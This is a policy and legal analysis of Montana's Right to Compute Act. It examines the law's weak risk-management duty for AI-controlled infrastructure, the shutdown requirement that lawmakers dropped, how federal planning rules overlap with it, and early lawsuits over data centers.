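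Several binding federal rules require plans. The Federal Power Act makes reliability standards mandatory for the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Penalties for violations can exceed $1 million a day. One standard, CIP-009, requires plans for recovering important control computers after a failure, and operators of major control centers must test those plans at least every 15 months. This requirement is close to the annual review and testing that Montana dropped. But a recovery plan might cover only restoring the AI system from a backup, not running the grid while the AI is off. The standards also don't cover local distribution lines and substations.

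The Safe Drinking Water Act requires drinking water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare an emergency response plan. The assessment must include computers and other automated systems, which would seem to cover AI that sets the chlorine dose, but it focuses on natural hazards and deliberate attacks. A model that misread a sensor and added too much chlorine would be neither, so a plan could meet the federal requirement without addressing that failure.

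Many federally licensed hydropower dams must have an emergency action plan that covers how to warn and evacuate people downstream. The plan doesn't have to explain how staff would regain control of the gates if software malfunctions. Chemical plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous substances must file a "risk management plan" with the Environmental Protection Agency. That plan covers preventing and responding to accidental chemical releases, unlike Montana's similarly named "risk management policy" for AI.

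Read literally, Montana's clause might accept any of these plans, since it doesn't require the plan to mention AI or even to cover the part of the facility that the AI controls. A chemical plant could then comply with a plan that addresses only chlorine leaks. A court could reasonably count a federal plan only if it addresses the risks of AI control, because the clause belongs to a section about infrastructure under that control. But the clause's wording is very broad, and the legislature may have wanted to spare operators a second set of paperwork.

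Ohio's bill avoids this problem because an operator's policy would have to conform to both federal regulations and an AI risk framework, so a federal plan alone would not be enough. South Carolina's bill copies Montana's clause unchanged.

If Montana courts adopted the literal reading, the law would require the least from the operators that federal agencies already regulate most closely. A large dam or a city water system could rely on an existing plan that never mentions AI. A town of 2,000 people that let AI run its water treatment would probably have to write a new policy, because the federal planning requirement for drinking water doesn't apply to systems that small.

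## How supporters and critics judged the law

Published opinions of the Act rarely mention the infrastructure duty. Most concern the limits on government, and some of the best-known comments were made in January 2025, when the bill still contained the shutdown requirement. Praise or criticism of the Act as a whole therefore doesn't reliably show what people think of its rule for power plants and dams.

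### Opinions of the infrastructure duty

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute gives the most developed defense of the duty in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). Barkley argues that because the Act refers operators to outside frameworks, such as NIST's, the guidance can improve without a new vote in the legislature, whereas a statute full of technical requirements would stay tied to the technology of the year it passed.

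This is a fair point about detailed technical rules, but the dropped shutdown provision required only a result (human control) and named no technology, so it was unlikely to go out of date.

Better guidance also helps only if operators have to use it. The Act requires only that a policy "considers" a framework, and it doesn't provide for later review or assign anyone to check the policy. If NIST published much better advice next year on disengaging AI from a dam's gates, an operator with a policy from this year wouldn't have to read it. Barkley writes that operators must "maintain" a policy, which would suggest keeping it current, but the Act uses the word "develop".

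Other comments on the duty are less substantial and rest on the mistaken accounts of the law. Captain Compliance, the vendor that said the Act required a kill switch and annual reviews, called the package reasonable. An anonymous commenter in an online thread, *Montana passes Right to Compute act*, read a similar description and called the rules "regulatory capture", meaning that they would protect large companies by making it expensive for small ones to compete. That objection has some force against a tested shutdown system, which costs money to build and staff, but very little against the document the law requires, which no one inspects.

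None of these opinions comes from an AI safety organization. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, criticized the general idea of a right to compute, but its published criticism did not address the infrastructure duty.

### The case for a right to compute

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the best-known argument for the Act in Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. He said that a right to compute "reverses the burden of proof", so that innovators are "innocent until proven guilty". A company would not have to show that its software was safe enough to be allowed.

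Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute, the think tank where the bill originated, told Pluribus News that the bill was partly a response to the more than 600 AI bills that states had considered the year before. Avery described the use of technology as an extension of fundamental rights and feared that requirements on developers and deployers would stifle startups and open-source models. Steve Cobb, who wrote an early model policy on the right to compute, said that existing law already punishes people who do bad things.

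That last argument works better for fraud than for infrastructure. After a fraud, a prosecutor can charge the swindler and a court can order repayment. If software opens a spillway gate at the wrong moment, a later penalty can't undo the harm to people downstream, which is why governments usually regulate dams to prevent failures.

The Act's early supporters don't seem to have seen a conflict between a right to compute and a shutdown rule. The bill that came from the Frontier Institute included a shutdown requirement, and Thierer greeted that version on X with "BOOM … THIS IS THE WAY!" The supporters' general case for computing freedom therefore doesn't explain why the requirement disappeared a month later.

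Barkley, writing after the Act passed, denied that it was a hands-off approach to AI, arguing that it "merely forbids broad, preemptive bans on tools" and that laws against deception, harassment and safety risks continue to apply. But the Act covers more than broad bans. It defines "government actions" to include any "condition, test, permit, or administrative practice" that restricts the common or intended use of computing. A rule requiring one kind of plant to test one kind of software might therefore have to meet the same standard as a broad ban.

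### The case against

Eric Gastfriend, the executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the right to compute "deeply out of touch". Gastfriend cited polls showing wide public support for some AI rules and warned against acting too late, as lawmakers had done with social media. The statement appeared in January 2025, before the amendment, so it does not address the weaker duty that Montana enacted. A supporter could accept the polls and reply that the Act still permits rules that pass strict scrutiny, although that test is demanding and many popular rules might fail it.

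Another objection is that the Act does not create the kind of right its supporters describe. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that the aim was to make computing "a fundamental right", and Keith Ammon, the sponsor of New Hampshire's proposed constitutional amendment, compared it to freedom of the press. Rights of that kind restrain the legislature itself. The Act is an ordinary statute, so the legislature can amend it, repeal it or declare that a new restriction satisfies it. The Act also protects only "lawful" computing, and the legislature decides what is lawful.

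On this view, the Act mainly restrains state agencies and local governments, which cannot rewrite state law. A constitutional amendment like the one New Hampshire rejected would have bound the legislature too.

This objection is largely right. The definitions cover "any law" and every branch of state government, and the Act's findings tie the right to the state constitution. But the courts decide what the constitution protects, whatever the legislature finds. If Montana's courts agreed with the finding, a company could use the right against the legislature, but the company's protection would come from the constitution and would survive the Act's repeal.

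Critics can also point to the Act's list of compelling interests. Free speech matters most when it protects something unpopular, but the list makes exceptions for harms, such as fraud, that most voters want regulated. The Act still has some force, however. Large data centers have become unpopular in parts of Montana, and one company is already using the Act against a city that restricted them.

### Could Montana still adopt a shutdown rule?

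The legislature could restore the shutdown requirement in its 2027 session by amending section 4, and nothing else in the Act would prevent this. A separate statute would also work, especially if it stated that it applied despite the Right to Compute Act. An operator might still challenge the new law under the state constitution and cite the 2025 findings in support. The larger difficulty is political, since a Senate committee removed the requirement without a dissenting vote.

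A state agency would have a harder time. It would first need authority from another law, because the Act gives no agency power over AI in infrastructure. It would then have to deal with the Act's central sentence, codified as section 2-10-204 (Montana Legislature, *Right to compute*, 2025).

The agency could first argue that a shutdown rule isn't a restriction, because a utility could keep using its AI as before, provided that staff had a way to disconnect it. The utility would reply that this proviso is a "condition" on using its own software, and the Act's definition lists conditions. The utility probably has the stronger argument if the rule requires expensive equipment or extra staff before the AI may run.

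The agency could also argue that a challenger must prove an infringement of property or free expression rights. Section 2-10-204 covers actions that restrict private computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". Those words could impose that requirement, or they could be the legislature's own statement that every such restriction infringes these rights. The second reading fits better with the Act's findings, which apply the strict test to "any restrictions" on lawful private computing and leave out the words about infringement.

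If the test applies, an operator could argue that lawmakers considered shutdown and decided against it, because the committee deleted it from the list of compelling interests and put a risk management policy in its place. The operator could add that the Act defines a compelling interest as one that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means", and that the legislature has already chosen a less restrictive means by requiring a policy.

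The agency's best reply is that the list "includes but is not limited to" its four items. The committee changed the list and section 4 together, so the new wording may only have kept the two consistent. The ability to shut down an AI system is also a means of protecting people from floods, poisoned water and long blackouts, and a court would have difficulty denying that this protection is an interest "of the highest order". A written policy is less restrictive, but it is not an equal substitute if the plant has no working way to disconnect the AI.

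The agency has the stronger argument. The deletion did not forbid the rule, but it removed a ready-made justification, so the agency would now have to support the rule with evidence. A careful rule would cover only AI whose failure could endanger the public and would let a plant fall back on conventional automation where people are too slow to take over. A rule that required a manual override for every machine-learning system at every listed facility would be much easier to defeat.

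An agency with the necessary authority could also take the more modest step of requiring each operator's policy to explain how staff would disconnect the AI. That rule would be close to the interest that remains on the list. But it would have the same main weakness as the existing duty unless the agency also required operators to carry out their policies.

A city or county would face the same test as an agency and would also need local authority over the facility, which it may lack for a power plant or a transmission line. But the Act protects the ability to "privately own or make use of" computing, so a city could still require a shutdown capability at the waterworks it owns and runs. That would cover many of the places where a failure would hurt the most people, without a change in state law.

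### Data centers as a first test

No one appears to have tried any of these routes. So far, the Act's practical effect has shown up in disputes over data centers, where local officials have had to decide whether they may still regulate them.

In Yellowstone County, Quantica Infrastructure proposed a data center on about 5,000 acres near Broadview. Residents objected to its likely effects on water and energy rates, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of voters to approve any data center. Vanderby (2026), in *How Montana’s ‘Right to Compute Act’ stymies data center regulation*, reported that the Act had effectively kept the county commissioners from acting. "We don't know what we have the power to do," said Mark Morse, who chairs the commission.

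The county had legal problems besides the Act. *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026) reports that when the commissioners voted in July 2026 to ask a court about the petition, their lawyers relied on *Treasure County v. Edlund*. In that case, the Montana Supreme Court struck down a citizens' initiative on wind farms because it went beyond counties' zoning powers. *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center* (Tollefson, 2026) reports that the county sued again in October over a new initiative that would force it to disclose its communications with the data center industry. Morse's remark is good evidence that the Act makes officials hesitate, but the petition might have failed even without the Act.

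Missoula County was less hesitant, and in July 2026 its commissioners approved a one-year moratorium on building or expanding data centers while planners wrote new rules. They cited noise, heat, air quality, and water and energy use. Noise could well count as a nuisance, which the Act lists as a compelling interest, but heavy electricity use is harder to classify as one. Commissioner Josh Slotnick expected a fight in the next session and told Drew that the legislature had "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done".

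The city of Missoula now faces a lawsuit under the Act. In October 2026 the city council broadened its definition of a data center to close what city staff called a "loophole" (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). The old rules had allowed computing equipment that filled less than half of a building, and CubCloud AI, a local company, complied because its equipment filled about 20 percent. *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (MATR, 2026) explains that the new definition depends on how a business uses the equipment, regardless of floor area.

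CubCloud sued the city on 4 November, arguing that the ordinance serves no compelling interest and is not narrowly tailored (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group representing the company, said that the city "targets data centers because it considers them the wrong type of business". He argued that a rule aimed at noise, light or pollution would not have applied to CubCloud.

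The Goldwater Institute is acting through the Big Sky Legal Project, which it runs with the Frontier Institute, according to westernmt.news' *New Legal Project Offers Free Constitutional Representation for Montanans*. The think tank that promoted the bill is therefore also helping to enforce it. Private groups can help enforce the law's limits on government because a company that the government restricts has an obvious reason to sue. The infrastructure duty has no comparable group of willing plaintiffs, since the people it might protect are unlikely to know whether their water plant has a risk management policy.

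Missoula's city attorney has said the city will defend the ordinance. As of the latest reports, in mid-November 2026, the court had not ruled.

A ruling could affect a future shutdown rule even though the case concerns zoning. The court may have to decide how much evidence a government needs to justify a restriction and how closely the restriction must match the harm. If it struck down the ordinance because CubCloud's small operation caused no nuisance, an agency would have to show that its shutdown rule did not cover harmless systems. That would be easier to show for a rule about dam gates than for a citywide limit on data centers. If the court accepted the city's general concerns about data centers, agencies could reasonably think that the Act leaves them more room to regulate than Yellowstone County's commissioners feared.
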